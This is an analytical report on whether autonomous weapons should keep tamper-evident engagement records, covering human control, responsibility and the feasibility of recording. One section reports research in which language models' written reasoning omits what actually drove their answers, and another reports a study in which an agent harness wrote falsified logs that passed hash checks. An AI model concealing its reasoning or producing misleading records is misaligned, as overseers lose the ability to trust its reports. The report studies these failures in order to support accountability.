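# Mandatory event recording for autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

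## Autonomous weapons, human control and event records

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Some states, lawyers and engineers want these weapons to keep a record of every engagement, meaning every use of force against one target or group of targets. An engagement record would include what the weapon sensed and did, and what people ordered, saw and approved. An event recorder is the hardware and software that makes and stores these records. A recording duty is a rule that obliges states to keep them, often only "where feasible".

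Supporters expect records to help investigators find out why a weapon killed the wrong people and who should answer for it. Critics reply that an attack can be fully documented even if nobody meaningfully controlled it. They fear that a recording duty would make weapons that states ought to ban or restrict look acceptable, which this report calls the legitimation objection. Some governments resist any binding duty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a CCW conference in November 2026 stopped short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one.

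Autonomous weapons have already killed people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024. These were probably the first such deaths. Another attack killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the Bakhmut attack that AI had identified the targets, and that inside the area chosen for the launch "we know everything will be dead". Software therefore chose the people to target within an area that a person had chosen. Whether this counts as human control depends on what the term means.

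### What counts as an autonomous weapon

On 4 September 2026, the CCW's drafting body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), agreed on a definition of a "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS), the term used in UN texts. As the lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), such a system is a combination of weapons and technological components that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

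The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats "selecting" as the core of the definition. Many guided missiles steer themselves to a target that a person has already chosen. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that US policy classes these "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because they engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected.

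The word "group" in the definition is difficult to interpret. Shortly before the GGE adopted its report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put an understanding of the word on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. If the people planning an attack have themselves identified a particular enemy formation, they have selected a group. If they give the weapon a category, such as tanks, and leave it to determine which objects in the area to engage, the weapon selects the targets and the definition covers it. In den Bosch added that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose. A weapon with an autonomous mode therefore counts even if its crew usually selects the targets manually.

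Software that only recommends targets, such as a program that sifts surveillance data and proposes buildings to bomb, falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon so long as a person decides on each target. The boundary is not entirely clear, however. Earlier drafts required the components of a weapon system to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate together. Sari points out that in a network where one node captures the data, another validates the target and a third fires, a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of the weapon merely because it can contribute. Human approval also does not guarantee control. In a briefing for British members of parliament, the campaign organisation Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must be more than someone pressing a button when a computer prompts them. Such approval may take a system outside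 the definition and still leave nobody in control of the attack.

### The rules on attack

Under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, every attack must satisfy three rules, whatever the weapon. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

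Distinction is nearly a sorting task for targets such as warships and military radars, which are military objectives by nature. Other things are military objectives only while they are put to military use. The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service. A weapon could recognise the bus without error, and striking it could still be unlawful. The same is true of soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC therefore wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature.

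*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) draws a narrower conclusion. It accepts that distinction limits when, where and how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but denies that the principle can support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The two positions overlap more than they seem to, because both leave room for a weapon that targets warships on the open sea but raise problems for one that targets men with rifles in a city.

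Proportionality is harder because it cannot be settled by measurement. Article 36, in an early paper on British policy, observed that nobody can say at what point civilian harm outweighs military advantage, so the commander has to make a moral judgement; legal scholars and governments also disagree about which harms and advantages to count.

All three rules bind people and states. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, says that IHL places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". In judging proportionality, a court would ask whether the commander who launched a drone had good grounds to expect a lawful result, given what the commander knew about the weapon and the place. Sensor data alone cannot answer that. In den Bosch told Reuters, in a report that ThePrint carried in March 2026, that some states see an accountability gap for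 new rules to close, while Russia and the United States are among those that consider existing law enough.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate and criticized an inconsistency in British policy. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. However, a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds, and added that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly.

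Article 36 replied that the ministers' promise ruled out no weapons, because somebody always sets some parameters for a mission and so every weapon is under human control in a minimal sense. It argued that meaningful control requires at least three things. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a given object as a target, and the effects the weapon will have there. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements applied to each individual attack. One attack might include several target objects, but control would stop being meaningful if the weapon went on to further attacks that each required new consideration of the target and context.

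The paper also discussed weapons that already fired automatically, such as the guns that warships use against incoming missiles. Article 36 reported the argument that these weapons are lawful because operators understand what triggers the sensor and decide where and for how long it runs. This idea persisted in later work. Moyes (2016) presented the concept of meaningful human control to a CCW expert meeting in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, and most later accounts have four components: an understanding of how the weapon behaves; a decision that takes the circumstances into account; limits on time, area and types of target; and the ability for someone to stop the weapon. The GGE's draft of December 2025 included all four in some form. It also limited the number of engagements a system may undertake on its own and barred the system from significantly changing its mission parameters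 without human involvement.

Exactly what people must control remains unsettled. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that the phrase "meaningful human control" had spread without the words "over individual attacks". Some people used it to mean control over weapon systems in general, and others to mean control over certain functions. A record of each engagement is the natural evidence if people must control individual attacks, but test reports and training files may be more useful if they must control the weapon system over its whole life.

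The UN drafts of 2025 and 2026 avoided "meaningful" and used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, suggests that the adjective hardly matters, and Article 36 itself once listed "appropriate" and "necessary" among the equivalents. Campaigners have been more concerned about the wording. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, published a programme for the GGE's last session that includes a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The ICRC kept the older phrase in the title of its statement to the November conference, *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

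The quarrel over wording reflects a question about when people must exercise control. At a consultation covered in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, In den Bosch asked delegates whether "context-appropriate" means that people may sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. On the day the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control. On that reading, the Bakhmut operators might have exercised enough control when they chose the field, whereas Article 36's reading would have required them to know a good deal about who was in it.

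### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed philosophical account of meaningful human control. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is truly their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this theory to people and machines acting together, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

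The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Reliable results are not enough, because a system can get the right answer for the wrong reason. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but in fact detected snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The test therefore has to be counterfactual. For example, the system would have to register children at the target if they were present but not if they were absent, and in each case act as the people responsible for it have reason to want.

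The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the weapon's design or use to understand both the system's capabilities and possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this condition can fail without anyone having bad intentions. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training.

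Tracing in this sense differs from traceability, a term the UN drafts use for the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a system came to its output and which people took part. An event recorder provides traceability and can support tracing, but it does not help with tracking.

Suppose a commander sends out a weapon to find mobile air-defence radars inside a fixed area for two hours. She has read the test reports, which warn of errors with covered vehicles, and she knows that she will answer for whatever the weapon hits. Most radar vehicles in the training images stood under camouflage netting, so the software has learned to look for netting, and the weapon destroys a market stall covered with it. The record preserves the camera image, the classification, her order and the limits she set, so investigators can easily trace the strike back to her. This satisfies the tracing condition, but tracking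 has failed because the weapon responded to netting, while the commander's reasons concerned radars and civilians. Engineers may use the record to repair the software, but the attack was not under meaningful human control when it happened.

A record also cannot supply tracing where it is missing, because tracing depends on whether someone understood the weapon before the attack. A log entry showing that the commander opened the test report is not very strong evidence that she understood it. If neither she nor anyone else understood the weapon, a complete record would document that lack of understanding.

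Two investigators who had a perfect record and agreed on the facts could still disagree about tracking, because the account does not specify whose reasons a weapon should respond to. The account also separates control from lawfulness. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and is plainly culpable.

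### The responsibility gap

The worry that nobody may be responsible for a machine's actions is older than the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". He argued that people who make or operate a machine that learns from experience cannot always predict what it will do, and that it is unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control. Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in 2007. He argued that if an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, its programmers can say they never claimed to predict its every action, its commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons in war is wrong, because just conduct in war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death.

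An obvious reply is that the commander chose to launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a version of this reply by the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argues that commanders who follow a proper targeting procedure will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as intended, and that commanders who ignore the procedure are at fault. The two philosophers agree that control does not always need a person deciding close to the moment of each strike, but they doubt that procedures alone enable commanders to understand what they are launching. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists questions a general would have to weigh, including whether the weapon can comply with IHL in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

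A recording duty addresses only part of this problem. Sometimes investigators cannot assign responsibility because they do not know what happened, and then a record may be all they need. In Sparrow's case, they know everything that happened and still find no one who meets the conditions for blame. A record's usefulness also depends on the kind of responsibility at issue. Strict liability requires little more than a causal link, which investigators can often establish from a log. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, and the capacity and opportunity to act otherwise.

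Control has to exist before and during an attack, while accountability, the process by which a person or state must explain its conduct and face consequences for it, comes afterwards. Article 36 made accountability one ingredient of meaningful control, but most campaigners also insist that accountability depends on control. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots told the GGE that meaningful accountability is possible only if there is meaningful human control. The coalition also argued, in comments on the draft, that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without traceability, and understanding those effects is part of controlling the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect tracing to help find someone to blame after an accident, but they also want people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent the harm. A recording duty could contribute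 to control in that sense if commanders learned from earlier records, or took more care because they expected someone to read the next one.

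## What a record of an engagement would contain

Engineers would have to draw on several existing formats to design an engagement record, because no common format covers all of it. Small drones lack a unified standard even for logging flight data, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026). In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) reviewed more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that captures a decision's inputs, logic, timing and human overrides together.

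The closest physical model is an aircraft's flight recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes a similar box for every robot, which would continuously store sensor inputs, motor commands, the robot's internal state and its AI's high-level decisions. Strike investigators would need all of this, as well as a record of what the commander ordered and what the operator saw. A full engagement record therefore has about six layers.

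| Layer | Question it helps to answer | Where the data originate |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Which system was this, and had anyone changed it since its last test? | On the ground, before launch |
| Human order and its limits | Who authorised what, where and for how long? | On the ground, before launch |
| Sensor data | What could the weapon detect? | On board |
| Classification, confidence score and rejected alternatives | What did the software take the object for, and what else did it consider? | On board |
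| Operator displays, inputs and timings | What did people see, and could they still stop the attack? | At the ground station |
| Release, impact and damage assessment | What did the weapon hit, and with what effect? | On board until impact, then from other drones or observers |

The record should cover software because an update can change how a weapon behaves from one mission to the next. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a recorder for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Each log entry includes the exact version of the code, the action the agent proposed, the rules that checked it, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the information the agent used, and who delegated the task. Recording the proposed and executed actions separately would be useful for weapons too, since a weapon can select one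 vehicle and hit another.

An order is good evidence only if it is specific. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) discusses a firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends. A logged click on a confirmation button supports this claim only if the approval covers the particular recipient and attachment. For a weapon, the equivalent details are the class of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes turning a mission plan into a legal instrument that software can check while the mission runs.

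The operator layer needs to record who had the authority to intervene and how much time they had. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a log of actions alone cannot establish whether a human was able to intervene. The layer also needs to record how old the operator's information was, because, as *Decision Age* (2026) explains, a symbol on a command display may look the same whether it is two seconds or four minutes old. The paper suggests dividing the age of the data by the age at which they become too old to act on. A result below one means the decision rested on current information, and the age stored at the time of the decision is evidence of due diligence.

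Confidence scores are harder to interpret. Recognition software usually gives each possible class of object a score between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.97 does not necessarily mean that the software is right 97 times out of 100. Schipper (2025) interviewed eleven people for *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, a study of the Dutch army. Interviewees were unsure what such a number means, or whether a weapon should fire at 97% or only at 99%. One explained that software trained on pictures of a vehicle in a forest might fail to recognise it in a city. The record should therefore include the highest score, the runner-up classes and the firing threshold.

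Lawyers would use these layers together. Russia bombed the theatre in Mariupol in 2022 although Ukrainians had written "children" in Russian outside it. Van Benthem, in *Responsible Deployments of Militarised AI*, imagines that an autonomous weapon had carried out the attack. One would need to ask whether the sensors detected the word, what the software inferred from it, how much risk of error the attacker tolerated, and whether the attacker could have gathered more information. The order, settings, images and scores would each supply part of the answer.

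### A worked example

The following example is invented. A captain orders a loitering munition to attack a truck-mounted rocket launcher. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one may attack a single vehicle inside a marked area during the 40 minutes after launch. Its firing rule requires a score of at least 0.90 in five images taken from different angles. One of Schipper's interviewees recommended this precaution because it removes many false alarms. The operator then has 20 seconds to abort. The weapon strikes at minute 31.

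| Time (min:s) | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| −15:00 | Ground station | Software 4.2; target library 17; minimum launcher score 0.90 in five images |
| −06:00 | Ground station | Captain 0417 orders: rocket launchers only; area A; 40 minutes; one attack |
| 00:00 | Munition and ground station | Launch |
| 12:40 | Munition | Object 1: launcher 0.58, cargo lorry 0.37, other 0.05; rejected |
| 30:12 | Munition | Object 2, lowest-scoring of five images: launcher 0.93, cargo lorry 0.05, other 0.02; position inside area A; image sent |
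| 30:20 | Ground station | Image and score appear on the operator's screen; image age 8 seconds; abort window opens |
| 30:28 | Ground station | Operator enlarges the image |
| 30:40 | Ground station | Abort window closes; no command |
| 30:41 | Munition | Dive begins |
| 31:00 | Munition | Last reading before impact |
| 38:00 | Second drone | Vehicle burning; analyst enters "destroyed, type unconfirmed" |

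Suppose people living nearby report that the vehicle was a lorry carrying steel pipes. If the entries are accurate, investigators can establish that the weapon attacked inside the area with nine minutes left, and that it followed its firing rule, which had led it to reject another vehicle 18 minutes earlier. They can also establish that the captain chose the class of target, the area and the duration, and that the operator had a picture on the screen for 20 seconds, looked at it more closely, and did not abort. The stored image may also show whether the vehicle was a launcher.

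The legal assessment depends on the information available at the time, so the entries made before the strike matter more to it than the picture of the burning vehicle. Van Benthem points out that calling a strike an accident does not make it lawful. Investigators would want to know whether anyone had tested target library 17 on lorries with long loads, and whether the captain had read the results. Those documents are not in the engagement record, so the entry naming the library is useful mainly because it leads investigators to them.

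The log does not show why the software scored the vehicle at 0.93. The firing rule is the easiest step to check, and it worked, since 0.93 is more than 0.90. One of Schipper's interviewees, a military programmer, liked such if-then rules because they are easy to check, and thought they made a weapon easier to review than a soldier working from memory. But the score comes from a neural network, a program that has learned from examples and contains millions of numbers instead of readable rules. An interviewee worried that a network might mistake a school bus for a tank because the two had similar headlights, and that nobody could explain the mistake afterwards. In the invented case, the record is least clear about the recognition step, which is the step that probably failed.

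The log also does not show what the operator understood. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) contains a sample drone log in which the pilot wants to go left, the controller sends a command and the drone receives it. A recorder can capture the command and its receipt, but not the pilot's intention. Similarly, the operator of the munition may have enlarged the image out of habit or because the load looked odd. They may have believed that a score of 0.93 left little room for doubt. Interviews after the strike might help, but by then the operator would know what the weapon had hit.

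### Why a model's own explanation is weaker evidence

Recording an explanation of the software's output would not reliably show what produced that output. Some AI systems can write out their reasoning in words, and some methods mark the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classification, but both kinds of explanation can be wrong.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence on written reasoning. In one experiment, researchers slipped an answer into a question and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Both are older models, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that tests of this kind may overstate the problem. They also give a hypothetical case closer to weapons, in which a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but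 classifies the cyclist as a fixed sign, and the written explanation is that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted that explanation would look for a fault in detection when the fault was in classification.

Explanations of image software have similar problems. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of medical imaging, reviews work in which the highlighted regions hardly depended on the model they were supposed to explain. Other researchers could shift the highlighting by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. In an example from *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026), the explanation highlights a cat although the model relied on the litter box next to it. An explanation of the invented strike might highlight the cab of the lorry even though the pipes had produced the score.

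Recorded inputs are better evidence because other people can examine them without relying on the model's account. They can look at the image themselves, or rerun the same software on it with one feature changed. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments of this kind on language models. One model misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to neutral letters, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had evidently caused the error. Three tools for reading the model's internal activity did not help another AI system predict the results of such experiments.

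Investigators of the strike could erase the pipes from the stored image and run software 4.2 on it again. If the launcher score dropped from 0.93 to 0.10, they would have good evidence that the pipes mattered. They would not have a complete explanation, and the result might depend on what they painted in place of the pipes, a difficulty that *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* also notes. They could not run this test from a log that contained only the score, because it requires the image and the exact version of the software.

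Bindschaedler and colleagues leave written reasoning out of their recorder, partly because it varies between models and versions. Solozobov accepts a similar limit for systems based purely on machine learning, where the proposed format records who and what authorised an output but is not meant to capture the model's internal reasoning. Storing an explanation as well does no harm, provided investigators treat it as one more output to test.

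### The arithmetic of "where feasible"

Whether a record is technically feasible depends on computing power, memory and whether the data can be retrieved from the weapon. For most weapons, retrieving the data is the main difficulty.

A munition that stored 200 bytes of flight and sensor readings 100 times a second would produce 12 megabytes (MB) in ten minutes. A 32-gigabyte memory card could hold more than 2,600 such recordings. Recording would also take little computing time. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so 100 events a second would occupy about half a percent of the computer's time. But they ran it on an ordinary Apple computer, and about one event in a hundred took far longer because the recorder was sealing a batch. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), which deals with autonomous cars, warns that logging competes with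 a vehicle's other tasks and that fast systems will have difficulty guaranteeing that they capture every detail. A weapon might therefore need a separate processor for its event recorder.

Transmission is much slower. The table below assumes a radio link that carries 50 kilobits a second, has no other traffic and loses no data. Sending 12 MB, or 96 million bits, takes 1,920 seconds.

| Data | Size | Time to send |
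|---|---|---|
| Digital fingerprint of the log | 32 bytes | 0.005 seconds |
| Summary of the engagement | 2 kB | 0.32 seconds |
| One compressed image | 50 kB | 8 seconds |
| Ten minutes of readings | 12 MB | 32 minutes |
| Ten minutes of video at 1 megabit a second | 75 MB | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The munition in the example produces 31 minutes of readings, about 37 MB, which would take 99 minutes to send. Most of them would be lost when the munition explodes at minute 31. A summary can be sent in a third of a second. The weapon can also send one image if it starts well before the dive, which is why the picture on the operator's screen was eight seconds old.

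A loitering munition detonates on impact, so armed forces do not expect to recover it (Center for the Study of the Drone, *Loitering Munitions*, 2017). A crash-proof box like the one in an aircraft would add weight to a weapon that already carries a warhead. A record is still feasible, but the weapon has to send the important parts while it is flying. Solozobov suggests three levels of detail for high-speed systems: basic timing data for every event, more context for a sample of events that cross some threshold, and full evidence for high-stakes decisions. On a munition, every reading might get a time stamp, every possible target a summary, and every attack an image and a full set of scores.

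Jamming is a more serious obstacle. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) describes how attackers can cut a drone's communications or feed it false satellite positions. Armed forces want autonomy partly because it lets a weapon continue when it loses contact with its operator. The on-board layers of the record are therefore most likely to be lost in attacks that nobody could supervise. If the link fails at minute 10 and never returns, the ground station has no record of the scores at minute 30.

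Jamming affects only some of the six layers. The software version, the settings, the order and its limits exist on the ground before launch, and the ground station can store its own displays and the operator's inputs even after contact is lost. A cheap munition facing heavy jamming can still have a complete record of who launched it, with what instructions and what software. Applying "where feasible" to the whole record would excuse states from keeping data that no enemy can jam. A more precise rule would require the ground layers in every case and apply "where feasible" only to data from the weapon in flight.

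Swarms worsen this problem and change what a record must contain. If ten munitions share the link, their summaries take 3.2 seconds to send and one image from each takes 80 seconds. If the drones divide detection, validation and firing among themselves, as in Sari's example, the attacking drone's log would be nearly useless by itself. Each entry would have to identify the message that prompted it, much as Bindschaedler and colleagues link an agent's action to the agent that requested it. Solozobov mentions a traceability format for military battle-management software that links data in this way, but it works only if all the programs use a common message system, which drones from several manufacturers might not do. However, drones in a swarm could store copies of each other's summaries, and a surviving drone might return with them.

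Recording is much easier for a reusable platform, such as an armed ground vehicle, a ship's gun or a drone that drops bombs and returns, because the crew can copy the full log by cable afterwards. How long the recorder keeps data still matters. According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, whereas a car's event recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds and overwrite the rest. In the invented case, a 30-second recorder would have lost the records of the vehicle that the weapon rejected at minute 12 and of the classification at 30:12.

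Ground stations are the best place to record engagements by expendable weapons with a working link. The War Zone's *Secretive Army Suicide Drone Smashed Mock Air Defenses During Advanced War Games* describes munitions whose operator sees the camera picture until impact, and a station that displays the video can also save it. Ukraine already does something like this on a large scale. *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026 and that the system carries over 75,000 video streams a day. The ministry's *Over 150,000 digital reports* explains that crews enter the drone type, route and mission, and that the software generates reports in place of the old paper forms.

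Ukraine's system also covers damage assessment. A fund under the Ministry of Digital Transformation checks video of each result, according to the defence ministry's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes*. Analysts interviewed for the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* sort the results into "hit" and "destroyed" and award points to the unit.

Ukraine's experience is strong evidence that even cheap, expendable drones can have some record of their use. It does not prove that full engagement records are feasible for autonomous weapons, because these drones have crews and usually a video link. The scheme's purpose also affects what it collects, since units earn points for confirmed strikes on enemy targets. A crew that hit a civilian car would have no such incentive to upload the video.

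### Making alterations visible

An engagement record may be evidence against the armed force that holds it, so outsiders need a way to tell whether anyone has changed it. The usual method is a hash chain, which relies on a hash function to turn any amount of data into a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long. The same data always produce the same fingerprint, but changing a single character produces an entirely different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct other data with a matching fingerprint.

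The event recorder numbers its entries e(1), e(2), e(3) and so on, and builds the chain as follows.

1. It starts with an agreed value h(0) and combines it with the first entry to compute h(1) = H(h(0), e(1)).
2. It combines that hash with the second entry to compute h(2) = H(h(1), e(2)), and continues in the same way. In general, h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i)), so each hash depends on every entry so far.
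3. At regular intervals it sends the latest hash to someone outside the armed force, who stores it with the date and time.
4. Investigators later recompute the whole chain from the entries and compare the result with the stored hash.

Suppose the munition's true score was 0.83 and an officer later changes the record to 0.93 to make the attack look compliant. The hashes of that entry and every later one would no longer match. The officer could recompute them all to make the chain look consistent, but the last hash would then differ from the one the outsider holds.

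Someone outside the operator's control must hold hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log the operator keeps still requires people to trust the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits but missed a change to the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. It also failed every time the operator showed different people different versions of the history, because each version was consistent. When the recorder also published hashes of its batches on a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers maintain, the researchers detected every alteration. A court, an ally or a treaty body could hold the hashes instead, without seeing any secrets, because nobody can read the log from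 its hash.

A munition could send a 32-byte hash in five milliseconds, even over a poor link. For continuous video or radio data, the recorder can hash one block at a time. *Spectrum of Liability* (2026) combines such a chain of hashes with outside time stamps, so that third parties can check when a radio recording was made. But a hash is useful only if the log survives. If the munition's memory burns after it sends the hash, investigators can prove that a log existed but not what it contained.

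### False and missing entries

A hash chain exposes changes made after the recorder has written an entry, but it does not detect an entry that was false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified a program that runs an AI coding agent so that the program wrote misleading logs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

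A weapon's record can be false or incomplete even if nobody falsifies it. If the enemy feeds the munition a false satellite position, the recorder will seal a false entry that the target was inside area A. If the camera points at the lorry, it will not capture the family behind the wall. A faulty clock can make it seem that the operator had 20 seconds to abort when there were only five. The drone-security survey recommends comparing flight data from several sources, which would help with positions and times but could not recover anything the sensors missed.

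The best protection against false and missing entries is a second record that someone else writes. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the program and the model, and compared it with the program's own log. This exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In a related test, a human panel reading carefully noticed only 37% of the alterations. All the traffic in the experiment passed through one point that the researchers controlled, an advantage military investigators would lack. On a battlefield, the second record might come from an observation drone, another unit's radar or the depot that issued the munitions. If the depot issued four munitions and the log contains three engagements, something is missing even if the log's seal is intact.

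Zhao's rule for such cases is that one reliable record of a strike outside the permitted area refutes the claim that every strike stayed inside it, but supporting the claim requires evidence that the records cover every strike. If the relevant log is lost, the claim cannot be decided, and investigators should report the loss as a failure of record-keeping, not as proof of an unlawful attack. An armed force could exploit this rule by deliberately losing incriminating logs, so a recording duty would also need to specify who must explain a gap and what happens if they cannot.

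## The case for requiring records

The legal argument for requiring records starts from states' existing duty to act on violations of international humanitarian law (IHL). Under the Geneva Conventions and their first Additional Protocol, states must search for people suspected of "grave breaches", which are serious war crimes, and either try them or hand them over to another state for trial. They must also suppress all other violations of IHL, for instance through disciplinary proceedings or new regulations. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concludes that a state breaks its international obligations if it fails to investigate allegations of serious violations.

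Supporters extend this duty to autonomous weapons in four steps:

1. States must investigate possible war crimes and identify the people responsible.
2. Investigators therefore need to know what people ordered, what they could foresee, and what the weapon did.
3. An autonomous weapon may select its target while nobody is watching, which leaves no human witness to the choice.
4. Without records, investigators may be unable to find out why the weapon attacked, and the state cannot meet its duty.

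*Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) describes traceability as a practical requirement for complying with existing law. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians, a national prosecutor, the International Criminal Court or a fact-finding commission has to determine whether the deaths resulted from a technical failure or from unlawful conduct by users or developers.

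The law has few detailed rules on how to investigate violations, so Michael Schmitt's *Investigating Violations of International Law in Armed Conflict* turns to state practice. Guidelines that the Geneva Academy and the ICRC published in 2019 call for independent, impartial, prompt and effective investigations, and encourage states to use all feasible means. Bo and colleagues add that a commander at the scene may have to preserve evidence, although continued fighting can make this impossible. They report that it is good practice to record decisions as people make them, so that, as one government legal adviser told them, "nothing disappears along the way".

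Records could matter even before an investigation opens. In the United States, officials investigate a report of civilian harm only if they first assess it as credible. They may dismiss a villager's report of an explosion if nobody knows that a weapon attacked at that time and place. Staff with an engagement record could match the report to a strike in minutes.

Survivors, wreckage and satellite pictures can help establish what an autonomous weapon hit, and the people who launched it can describe their orders. But this evidence does not show what the sensors detected or which other objects the software rejected. Nobody argues that a rifle is unlawful because it keeps no log, though supporters of mandatory recording can reply that investigators can ask the soldier why they fired. The soldier may lie or forget, but investigators have no similar way to learn why an autonomous munition struck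 its target once it has exploded. The argument for requiring records is therefore strongest for weapons that operate out of contact with their operators, and weaker for a ship's gun whose crew watches every engagement on a screen.

Bo and colleagues go further, concluding that a weapon that prevents a state from tracing conduct is probably incompatible with IHL and that states should not deploy it. A government could accept the duty to investigate and still reject this conclusion, because the treaties let each state choose its methods of investigation. Supporters want an explicit recording duty partly to rule out that argument, and in 2026 they proposed adding operational logs to the UN text.

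### Who supports records, and how much they ask for

Several governments have endorsed the underlying idea, though for different reasons. Portugal told the GGE in 2020 that every use of force must be traceable to the person operating the machine. In 2021, France and Germany called for procedures to report incidents. The United Kingdom argued in 2018 that armed forces should keep an auditable trail of who decided to field a weapon and why they judged it suitable. It added that accountability might improve because of "the automated recording systems that an autonomous system would need to legally operate". The United States argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons could make it easier to investigate incidents and correct mistakes.

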